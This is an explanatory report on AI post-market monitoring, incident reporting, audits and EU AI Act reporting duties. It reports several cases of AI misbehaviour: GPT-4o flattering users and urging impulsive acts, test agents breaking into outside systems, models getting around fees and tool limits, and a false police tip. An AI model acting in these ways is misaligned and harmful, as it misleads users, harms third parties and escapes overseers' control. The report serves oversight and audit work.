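# Post-market surveillance and incident reporting for AI products, and their use in audits

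## What post-market surveillance, incident reporting and audits are for

Post-market surveillance is everything companies and public authorities do to monitor a product after its release. Incident reporting is the part of that work in which someone who knows of a failure tells someone who can act on it. An audit assesses a product, or the company behind it, against stated claims or standards. Most examination of AI products happens before release, but many failures appear only once people use the products.

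In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT, after putting it through the company's usual checks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline evaluations (stored test questions, scored without real users) generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them towards impulsive actions. None of the launch tests had tracked this behaviour, known as sycophancy. OpenAI began restoring the old version on Monday.

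### Who watches and who audits

The word "market" in these terms comes from product law, which divides monitoring responsibilities between the seller and the state. Providers carry out post-market monitoring. A provider is the organisation that develops an AI system and puts it on the market (called a "developer" in US laws). The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which lists the definitions in the European Union's AI Act, describes post-market monitoring as everything providers do to "collect and review experience gained from the use of AI systems" so that they can see whether anything needs correcting immediately. National authorities carry out market surveillance. They check products already on sale and can take measures against them. OpenAI's weekend of reading usage data was post-market monitoring, and no authority took part. There is often also a deployer between the provider and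 the public, which is an organisation such as a bank or a hospital that uses the AI system in its own work.

Post-market surveillance, incident reporting and audits are all meant to find incidents and near misses. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and a near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines an audit as a comparison of how a product really behaves with clearly stated expectations. Audits are usually labelled by who carries them out. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product; in-house AI ethics teams often do this. In a second-party audit, the customer or someone the customer hires examines it, as when a public agency has a facial recognition system checked for bias before buying it. In a third-party audit, an independent body does so, and one of the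 paper's examples is the US Food and Drug Administration examining a medical AI tool before it goes on sale. People also use "third party" for a consultant chosen and paid by the audited company, but Raji and colleagues point out that such work may not amount to external oversight at all. Anyone judging an audit should therefore find out who chose the auditor and who paid.

A pre-deployment audit is one that finishes before release. EU product law requires a similar check, called a conformity assessment, to show that a product meets the legal requirements before anyone sells it.

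### The loop that older industries aim at

Reports on products in use can serve both learning and accountability, but the two purposes conflict. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) examined nine safety-critical industries in the United States and found that few reporting systems achieve both, because people who expect a fine do not volunteer their mistakes. Mandatory reporting can still reduce harm. Wei and Heim cite a study of data breaches in which a duty to notify state attorneys general cut consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because firms became more careful.

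Wei and Heim describe learning from incidents as a cycle in which reports lead to investigation and analysis, these lead to changes, and somebody then monitors the effect of the changes. The cycle can be divided into five steps, from the first sign of trouble to the next product test. OpenAI went through a version of each in little more than a week.

1. Detect: someone notices that the product has failed. OpenAI's staff spent two days after the rollout watching early usage and feedback.
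2. Report: whoever noticed tells people who can act, such as the provider, an authority or other companies with a similar product. OpenAI published first details within days and a long account on 2 May.
3. Investigate: someone works out what happened and why. OpenAI's early finding was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, combined badly. One of them fed users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into training. Together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.
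4. Correct: the provider repairs or withdraws the product. OpenAI altered the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night and then put the earlier version back, which took about 24 hours.
5. Revise the test: the people who examine products before release add a check for this failure. OpenAI began building sycophancy evaluations into its launch process and committed itself to blocking launches over behavioural problems, even where the usage figures look good.

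An audit belongs to the fifth step. The auditor applies the test or checks that someone else applied it properly, so an audit can find only the kinds of failure that someone has thought to look for. An auditor who reviewed OpenAI's results in mid-April would probably have found them in order. A more perceptive auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy but that no launch test measured it.

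Each of the earlier steps produces something that this auditor lacked. Detection shows how people actually use a product. With enough reports, an auditor can see whether a failure is a one-off or common to many products, and an investigation finds the cause that a new test must target. After a correction, an auditor can check the claim that the problem was fixed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general advantage of reporting, which is that regulators can learn of dangers nobody had listed in advance if the rules define a reportable event by its bad outcome. Audits are weak at finding such dangers.

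Pressure to revise a test can come from outside the organization that runs it. Raji and colleagues recount that the regular facial recognition test run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology did not measure differences between demographic groups until 2019. It began to do so after Gender Shades, an audit by an outside group, the Algorithmic Justice League. For years, the test had failed to detect that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times as likely as white men to be misidentified.

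Aviation is the standard example of an industry that learns from incident reports. Its best-known reporting channel, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, has received more than two million reports since 1975. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates the airlines but leaves NASA to run the system. NASA removes identifying details, and with certain exceptions the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that takes aviation as its example, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, in part because the industry keeps examining itself. Better safety equipment and training also contributed. The model is hard to transfer to other industries. When US railways copied it, again with NASA in charge, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim call the learning cycle for AI "not yet mature"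 because the field has no agreed way of classifying incidents, investigating them or judging whether a remedy worked.

### Why AI products are hard to follow after release

That immaturity is partly due to the field being new, but AI products also have features that make every step of the loop harder than it is for aircraft or drugs.

AI products change while keeping the same name. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year in ChatGPT, and OpenAI did not announce the April one beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle. That update made the model sycophantic and was live for less than a week. A user who complained in May that "GPT-4o" had encouraged a reckless decision could hardly have known which version it was. Some systems also keep learning from use, which the preamble to the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives as a reason for monitoring them.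 Audit findings can also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that a conclusion that was accurate when the auditor wrote it may mislead in some respects within days or weeks. It recommends that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds and carry out an event-triggered review after a serious incident or a major release.

One model can also be used in many products. A fault that surfaces in a tutoring app may also be present in a bank's customer assistant, even if neither company knows that they share a supplier. Different models can share weaknesses too. Bommasani and colleagues note that a trick that gets one developer's model to ignore its safeguards often works on other developers' models. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if somebody has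 audited the model too.

Post-market surveillance can also reveal uses that nobody tested. A medicine has listed indications, and under the AI Act a provider states an intended purpose, but people ask a general-purpose chatbot about anything. OpenAI admitted that it had not made deeply personal advice a primary focus, although people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, so they largely didn't cover ordinary people asking whether to leave a job or a marriage.

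Some harm is visible only in the aggregate. One flattering answer is hardly an incident, but flattery across millions of conversations might be, and no individual user can see that pattern. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Perset and Aranda (2024) chose the wording "event, circumstance or series of events" to allow for small incidents that add up to a serious one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsettled whether harm that one model causes across many people or deployments counts as one incident or many.

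Finally, different people hold different pieces of the evidence. The provider may have the model's logs, the deployer knows what its staff did with the output, and the user knows how things turned out. In a European Commission poll about faulty consumer products that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of people with a problem reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a public agency. If AI follows the same pattern, most complaints will go to the makers of apps, while the developer of the model holds the records that could explain them. Providers' automated alarms do not replace reports from people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services running generative AI in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those incidents were faults in running a service, and harm to a person who never contacts the provider should be even harder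 for a monitor to detect.

### What counts as an incident

Before any of this evidence can be passed on, someone has to decide that an event qualifies as an incident, and the main definitions differ. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard", a category in which Perset and Aranda include near misses. The AI Act has no general term for incidents. Its "serious incident" covers the more serious harms on much the same list and, like the OECD's definition, requires that the harm has happened. The AI Incident Database counts any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system played an important part.

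Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), an event is a near harm only if the system helped start a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm and something independent of the system stopped it. A built-in safeguard that works as designed does not count as independent. Three of the cases below come from the guide; the injury in the first row is added for contrast.

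| Event | OECD | EU AI Act | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot moves dangerously and injures a worker | Incident | Serious incident, if the injury is serious | Incident |
| A robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power | Hazard | Not a serious incident | Incident (near harm) |
| A robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down | Arguably a hazard | Not a serious incident | Usually not an incident |
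| A bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer with a cloned voice | Hazard | Not a serious incident | Incident (near harm) |

The robot in the second row has the same fault as the one in the first. The two events are about equally useful to an auditor, but a file of serious incidents would contain only one of them. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Nobody has shown that AI failures follow the same proportions, but if they come close, a system that records only events that caused harm leaves out most of the events people could learn from.

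There are also good reasons to define reportable incidents narrowly. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that a government reporting scheme begin with a tightly defined set of harms, because broad criteria in other fields have sometimes buried the useful reports. Companies also need to be able to tell which incidents they must report. A statute and a learning database may therefore both be right to set different thresholds. But their records should not be treated as equivalent, and an absence of serious incidents does not show that there were no near misses. Raw totals are also misleading when sources define incidents differently. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, its tracker keeps hazards as a separate category, so its incident count and that of the AI Incident Database measure different things.

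Under any of these definitions, little of the loop is visible for AI today. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) studied publicly documented incidents and found evidence of continuous monitoring in only 9.4%. Of the incidents that the EU's duty to report serious incidents would cover, 82.9% showed no evidence of a report. Correction was much more common: 57.5% of incidents involved some form of recall, suspension or removal, mostly in reaction to events. Companies may monitor and report out of public view, but an outside auditor can do little with records that never leave the company. Three questions follow: what the law requires companies to report today, why auditors seldom use those reports, and what would change that.

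## Finding out that a deployed AI system has failed

The first person to notice that a deployed AI system has failed is often outside the company that built it. Some failures trigger an automated alarm at the provider. The provider finds others months later in its logs, or learns of them through complaints, research or the press. Each channel is more likely to reveal certain kinds of failure, so it matters to an auditor which channels the incidents in a file came from.

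### Automated monitors

Monitors work best on technical faults. On 14 May 2025 a code change broke part of ChatGPT's image generation. According to the incident report by OpenAI (2025), the first faulty component went live at 10:10, engineers received an alert at 10:30, and error rates were back to normal at 10:50. OpenAI still listed gaps, including alerts that were poor at detecting mismatched data formats between services. But this failure was easy to detect because the broken requests returned an error code, which a monitor can count. The same method would miss a fluent answer containing dangerous advice, because such an answer returns no error code.

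Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, measured how much such monitoring misses. They used Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024 to compare generative AI services with the company's other cloud services. Engineers and customers, rather than monitors, reported only 13.7% of incidents in the other services, against the 38.3% for generative AI that Sidhu and colleagues cite. Monitors of the AI services also raised more false alarms (11.0% against 3.8%). One reason for these differences is that 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview. Another is that many of the monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. One typical alarm went off when more than 4% of calls had failed over an hour, so it could not detect bad answers from calls that succeeded. Users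 often had to report those cases themselves.

Late or vague detection also wastes staff time. Chen and colleagues found that incidents reported by people often went to the wrong team first, and that generative AI incidents took about 70% longer to bring under control than others. Monitors did better in a second study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), where they caught about 74% of high-severity incidents in services running language models. Both studies cover only service faults, not harm to people.

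To detect harmful content and behaviour, providers use classifiers, programs that sort text or actions into acceptable and suspect. Sidhu and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which fast classifiers screen inputs and outputs in real time, slower ones re-examine whatever the fast ones flag, and periodic reviews cover the accumulated logs. Classifiers can also stop harmful actions. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes one that checks whether a model is trying to break out of a test environment. If so, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

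Monitoring with classifiers means that software scans everything users write and somebody has to work through the alerts. A more sensitive classifier misses fewer failures but produces more alerts, and Sidhu and colleagues expect that balance to get harder to strike as systems grow. Like pre-release tests, classifiers also depend on someone having thought of the failure first. The flattering replies from the model OpenAI released in April 2025 would probably have passed a filter for prohibited content, since most of them were merely bad advice.

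### Searching the logs afterwards

A company can find failures it had no alarm for by searching its records later, provided it kept those records and looks in the right ones. Anthropic's searches in 2026 show how much depends on looking in the right records. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic began searching after OpenAI disclosed that its own test agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

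Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched for cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An AI agent first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and Anthropic identified three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering records to share with METR, an independent evaluator. Those transcripts included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

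Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) came from a search for milder misbehaviour. It covers models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around a token or a fee that protected data, or used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

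Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and performing them on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The site's records show the tip marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. Anthropic found the submission in late September (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026), 81 days after the event. Hoefer also describes a model that filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website between May and August, after a practice version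 of the form failed to load.

These failures happened in tests and internal use, where the provider controlled the task, held the complete transcript and had no customer privacy to protect. Discovery still took about ten weeks in the Philadelphia case and seven months for the January incident. Failures during customer use could well take longer to discover, although released products run with some safeguards that Anthropic had switched off in its cybersecurity tests. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the October report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed. The report therefore can't support an estimate of how common the behaviour is.

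Log review also poses the most serious privacy problem of any channel, because it requires the company to keep conversations. Sidhu and colleagues note that replacing names with codes or pooling the data may not be enough to prevent re-identification. Sometimes the developer has no logs, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that this makes it harder for developers to observe incidents, so they want reporting to cover the whole supply chain.

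### Deployers, users and other outsiders

A deployer sees what happened after the model produced its output. In a hospital that uses an AI tool to write up appointments, clinicians correct the drafts, and their corrections record the tool's errors. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, give the example of a tool that tends to go wrong when a patient must take medication on a schedule. Each of those drafts could look like a successful request in the provider's monitoring. But a deployer catches only the errors its staff recognise, and one hospital can't tell whether others have the same problem. Writing up complaints takes clinicians' time, and a useful complaint may contain a patient's record that the hospital cannot simply send to the provider.

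Users notice failures that nobody thought to look for. Dai and colleagues credit them with exposing ChatGPT's sycophancy in April 2025, when people posted examples of the model encouraging them to stop taking medication or endorsing conspiracy theories, and so many described the same problem that OpenAI noticed. That fault was unusually well suited to social media because it seemed to affect everyone, anyone could reproduce it, and the results were often funny or alarming. A fault that affects a small group and produces unremarkable screenshots may never spread. Providers can read public posts with little effort, but the posts mix real experiences with answers that users provoked for amusement, and the people posting give up some privacy.

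Some of the people harmed are not users. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most involved failures in how people used the system, while the harm fell on others besides the user. Someone who appears in a fake video may have no account with the company whose model produced it, and so no way to report the video through the product.

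Outside researchers can test a product systematically and sometimes find a danger before it has hurt anyone. In June 2026, for example, a University of Toronto team showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes strategy as it spreads. Outside researchers usually lack the provider's logs, so they can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens. Matias and Zhang write that some training methods give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that no reliable method exists to minimise this. Companies also pay outsiders for reports through "bug bounties", but Dai and colleagues note that these schemes typically fix one fault at a time and don't look for patterns across reports.

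Journalists can take up a case that the company has ignored or denied, and can find evidence in court files and from witnesses that no log contains, but they usually need an identifiable victim or a well-known company to make a story. Their work takes none of the provider's staff time, but publication can expose the victim. Journalism matters more for AI than for most products because the public collections of incidents depend heavily on the news.

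### The public incident databases

Four collections are in common use.

| Collection | Where its records come from | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Reports that members of the public submit, with a leaderboard to encourage them | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Automated collection of news from around the world | Actual harm, with hazards in a separate category |
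| AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) | Includes public submissions | Events that have become public and caused, or could cause, harm |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Records from the AI Incident Database | The same incidents, sorted by cause and by type of risk |

On 13 October 2025, the AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents, based on 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* used a later snapshot containing 1,365 incidents. The MIT tracker reuses these records, so it cannot independently confirm a trend in the database.

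Anyone searching the AI Incident Database for failures similar to their own product's may miss some if they use only the category labels, so it helps to search the full text too. The database hosts several classification schemes, and Sidhu and colleagues found that none covers every record. Many entries also contain little information about how a model fails. Dai and colleagues cite an entry about New Orleans police using banned facial recognition software. The harm came from the decision to use the software, so the entry describes no error that an auditor could test for.

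News coverage affects which incidents enter the AI Incident Database. Abraham and colleagues warn that the database underrepresents minor events and overrepresents prominent ones. The database also influences news coverage. In early 2026 it published a blog post that described deepfake fraud (fraud using AI-made imitations of real people) as a default business model. Four days later the *Guardian* ran a headline about fraud on an "industrial scale" and attributed the finding to a study. Such coverage can make journalists and readers more alert to the next case, which then becomes more likely to enter the database.

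For these reasons the number of entries is not a failure rate. Roughly, it is the product of three quantities:

entries = amount of use × failures per use × reporting fraction

The reporting fraction is the share of all failures of a given kind that anyone reports. Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations a month, fails badly in one out of every 100,000, and 2% of those failures reach a database. That makes 100 failures and two entries. A year later the chatbot handles 50 million conversations a month, the failure rate has halved, and press interest has raised the reporting fraction to 4%. That makes 250 failures and ten entries, so the number of entries has risen fivefold even though the failure rate has fallen.

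Reporting delays also distort incident counts. Abraham and colleagues found that incidents with automated vehicles were reported an average of 170 days after they happened, so counts for the most recent six months will tend to be too low. Estimating a failure rate from such counts requires outside data on how much the product is used and how people report incidents.

### How often the provider finds out first

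*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (May 2026) is the most detailed attempt to find signs of monitoring in the public record. Its three researchers selected incidents from 2020 to 2026 from the 1,365 records, then excluded malicious misuse, misinformation, scams, copyright disputes and other cases of limited relevance, which left 480. They used software to search the reports and database fields for evidence about compliance with nine provisions of the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law and the voluntary risk framework of the US standards institute NIST. For each provision that applied, the software classed an incident as compliant, partly compliant, non-compliant or lacking sufficient evidence.

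Internal monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court cases revealed the other 456. For 77.1% of the incidents, there was no evidence of the post-market monitoring that the AI Act describes.

These figures reflect what the public can see more than what companies do. The software searched for keywords in mostly news stories, and journalists have little reason to mention a company's monitoring system. The researchers describe the coding as no substitute for a legal judgement. Most of the companies also could not have broken the AI Act's monitoring rule, because the sample goes back to 2020, the EU adopted the Act only in 2024, and the duty for high-risk systems does not yet apply.

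In the study's most striking comparison, 87.5% of the incidents detected internally counted as wholly or partly compliant with the monitoring rule, against 5.3% of the rest. This result is partly circular, because the way an incident came to light was one of the inputs to the compliance score, so incidents found by internal monitoring were bound to do better. Even without that problem, the result would be fragile because one group had only 24 incidents.

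Selection also explains why the 5% seems to contradict the Microsoft data, in which monitors caught about 62% of incidents. Chen and colleagues counted faults in the company's own files. A fault that engineers repair within the hour, like OpenAI's broken image generator, rarely makes the news and so rarely enters a public database. The 5% therefore doesn't estimate the share of all failures that providers detect, but it does suggest that providers have seldom been the first to reveal failures that grew into public incidents. An auditor with access to the company can get a better figure by asking for its internal incident list, including when each incident happened, when it was discovered, and which person or system detected it first.

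### Two proposals for better detection

Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting to turn scattered complaints into evidence about a particular product. People affected by one named system would report their own experiences, and an administrator would combine the reports over time to learn how the system behaves. Certain patterns in the reports would then lead to action.

Dai and colleagues base their proposal for AI incident reporting on the US reporting system for vaccine side effects, which two federal health agencies run. A single report of heart inflammation after a vaccination proves little, but when such reports are more frequent than usual, as they were for COVID-19 vaccines, the agencies investigate. In a hypothetical version for ChatGPT, users would submit a transcript with a note. If the reports showed that a new model was dangerously flattering, OpenAI would restore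 the old one and examine why its internal evaluations had missed the problem.

The provider, a deployer or an outside body could run the reporting scheme. A provider can check reports against its logs but may not want to publish the results, while a non-profit organisation may be willing to publish but cannot check the logs. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Any such scheme would depend on people realising that an AI system was involved, and someone whose loan application fails may never learn that. Groups also differ in how readily they complain, so a cluster of reports is a reason to investigate but does not by itself show that the system has failed.

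Abraham and colleagues start from the other end, with the incident counts that already exist. Health agencies had to act during the COVID-19 pandemic on case numbers they knew to be incomplete, and they did so by judging which phase an outbreak had reached. The same could work for a type of AI harm, which Abraham and colleagues place in one of six phases:

1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded a case, which may only mean that nobody has looked.
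2. Rare occurrence: cases appear now and then.
3. Rapid expansion, unmitigated: cases grow faster than use of the technology.
4. Endemic, unmitigated: cases settle at a persistently high level.
5. Endemic, mitigated: cases continue, but countermeasures have made them fewer and milder.
6. Rare, mitigated: controls work, though some risk remains.

A harm can also return to an earlier phase if a countermeasure stops working. Each phase needs a different response, from early-warning monitoring to mandatory reporting and audits.

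To assess a harm, analysts first correct the incident counts for late reports, then divide them by a measure of use and adjust for media attention. They use a statistical model to detect shifts in the resulting series, and a panel of experts makes the final decision. Abraham and colleagues tried this on automated vehicles because California requires companies to report collisions and miles driven, which gave them more reliable data to compare with the news-based database. That database held only 75 automated-vehicle incidents over more than ten years, and 57% of the months had none. They concluded that the statistics alone were inadequate for judging risk but could inform the experts.

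Most AI products have no record of use comparable to mileage. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to estimate use from the number of "stars" given to eight popular software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, with older stars given less weight. Stars measure programmers' interest and only loosely track how many fakes people make. A provider knows how many conversations its product handles, so it could easily publish that figure and remove one of the three unknowns. The boundaries between phases would still be a matter of judgement, and Abraham and colleagues accept that analysts might draw them differently.

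## Deciding whether an event must be reported in the European Union

Whether a provider must report a failure to an authority in the EU depends first on what failed. The AI Act contains one reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applications, and a separate one for the most capable general-purpose models. As of December 2026, only the duty for general-purpose models has any practical effect. The duty for high-risk systems is formally in force but will not cover any systems until December 2027.

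A provider, or someone checking its decision, can take the questions in this order:

1. Had the product reached the market or entered service? The Act exempts research and testing before that point, although lawyers disagree about tests that affect outside systems.
2. Is it a high-risk system or a general-purpose model with systemic risk? If it is neither, the Act requires no incident report.
3. Does the duty already apply to this product, given its type and the date of its first sale?
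4. Has one of the listed harms occurred?
5. Did the product cause the harm, at least indirectly?
6. Which deadline applies, and when did the provider learn of the event?

### High-risk systems

Two groups of AI systems are high-risk under the Act. The first is stand-alone systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, policing and border control. The second is AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An ordinary chatbot is in neither group unless its provider intends it for one of the listed uses.

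According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, providers must have a monitoring system that actively collects, documents and analyses data on how these AI systems perform after release, for as long as they are in use. The data may come from deployers or elsewhere, and must allow the provider to tell whether the AI system still meets the legal requirements. Police forces and other law enforcement deployers do not have to supply sensitive operational data, so monitoring will probably be weakest for the tools they use. The provider also writes a monitoring plan as part of the technical documentation, so anyone who examines that documentation before release can see how the provider intends to look for failures later.

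The reporting duty is in Article 73. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it occurred. The definition, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four harms:

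- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Indirect causation matters because many high-risk systems advise people rather than act on their own. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats a system as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. In one of its examples, an AI system misreads a medical image and a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis. The doctor's part in the error does not excuse the provider from reporting. However, the draft excludes harm from users' unexpected mistakes and from uses that were neither intended nor foreseeable. Providers write the statement of intended purpose themselves, so they have some influence over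 what is excluded.

The draft also suggests thresholds for the four harms. A longer stay in hospital can be serious harm to health, as can a psychological illness that keeps someone from everyday activities. Permanently losing patient records can make a disruption irreversible. The threshold for fundamental rights is harder to apply. The Act does not require the infringement to be serious, but the draft would limit reports to those that significantly interfere with people's rights "on a large scale", without giving a number for that scale.

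Some serious failures of high-risk systems will never be reported under Article 73. If a provider of an Annex III system already has an equivalent duty to report under another EU law, the AI Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The same limit applies to medical devices. The draft extends it to AI in electricity, water and road traffic, because operators there report disruptions under EU laws on critical services and cybersecurity. An auditor checking whether an AI system has ever caused a power cut would also have to search reports made under those laws.

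### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Under Article 55(1)(c), the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The provider reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate.

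Article 55 sets no number of days, and the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign, supplies the missing detail. Its deadlines, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them, largely match those for high-risk systems:

| Event | High-risk system (Article 73) | General-purpose model with systemic risk (Code of Practice) |
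|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement" across several member states | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of a model's weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights duties | 15 days | 15 days |

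These deadlines are outer limits. Under Article 73, a provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and it may send an incomplete report first. Under the Code, the provider then sends an updated report every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It may report similar incidents together if it meets the deadline for the earliest one.

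Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that have signed the Code. A company that has not signed must still report without undue delay, but has no agreed deadline in days. Signing the Code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act.

One failure can fall under both duties. If a hiring tool runs on another company's model, the tool's maker may have to report to a national authority and the model's developer to the AI Office. National authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident, so the Commission should be able to connect the two reports. An auditor who works for only one of the companies might see only part of the evidence.

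### What applies in December 2026

An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed the AI Act and took effect on 27 July 2026. It postpones the main obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

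Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reports, kept their starting date of 2 August 2026. The amended Article 113 postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and these two articles are in Chapter IX. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the Omnibus leaves the starting date unchanged for obligations it does not address.

Even so, Articles 72 and 73 do not yet cover any systems. Both concern high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a system high-risk, Article 6, is in the postponed Section 1. Although Annex III already lists the systems that will count as high-risk, Article 111(2), which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market when Chapter III starts to apply, unless the design of those systems changes significantly from that date.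 A provider selling a hiring tool in December 2026 therefore has no duty under Article 73 to report its failures. This is an inference from how the provisions fit together, but the rest of the Omnibus supports it. For machinery, for example, the Commission must write equivalents of Articles 72 and 73 into the separate machinery law by August 2028, in step with the other high-risk rules.

The exemption for older systems could last well beyond 2027. The Omnibus explains that once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system, it can keep selling the same type and model without new obligations as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but tools that only private employers use have no such deadline. How long the exemption lasts will depend largely on which changes count as significant, so a provider that wants to avoid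 the new duties has a reason to describe its updates as minor.

The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for stand-alone systems begin. Providers can therefore fit the plan to their own organisation, but auditors may find the plans harder to compare.

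The guidance on serious incidents is also late. The Act required it by 2 August 2025. The European Commission published a draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November, according to its *AI Act* (2025) consultation page. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission appears not to have issued a final version by early December 2026. The draft has blanks where examples should go, so its thresholds show how the Commission was thinking but may change.

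The position is much firmer for general-purpose models. The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 and soon sent more than 30 providers information requests that included questions about post-market monitoring. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and where these had affected the EU, which suggests that it did not have complete incident reports. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May.

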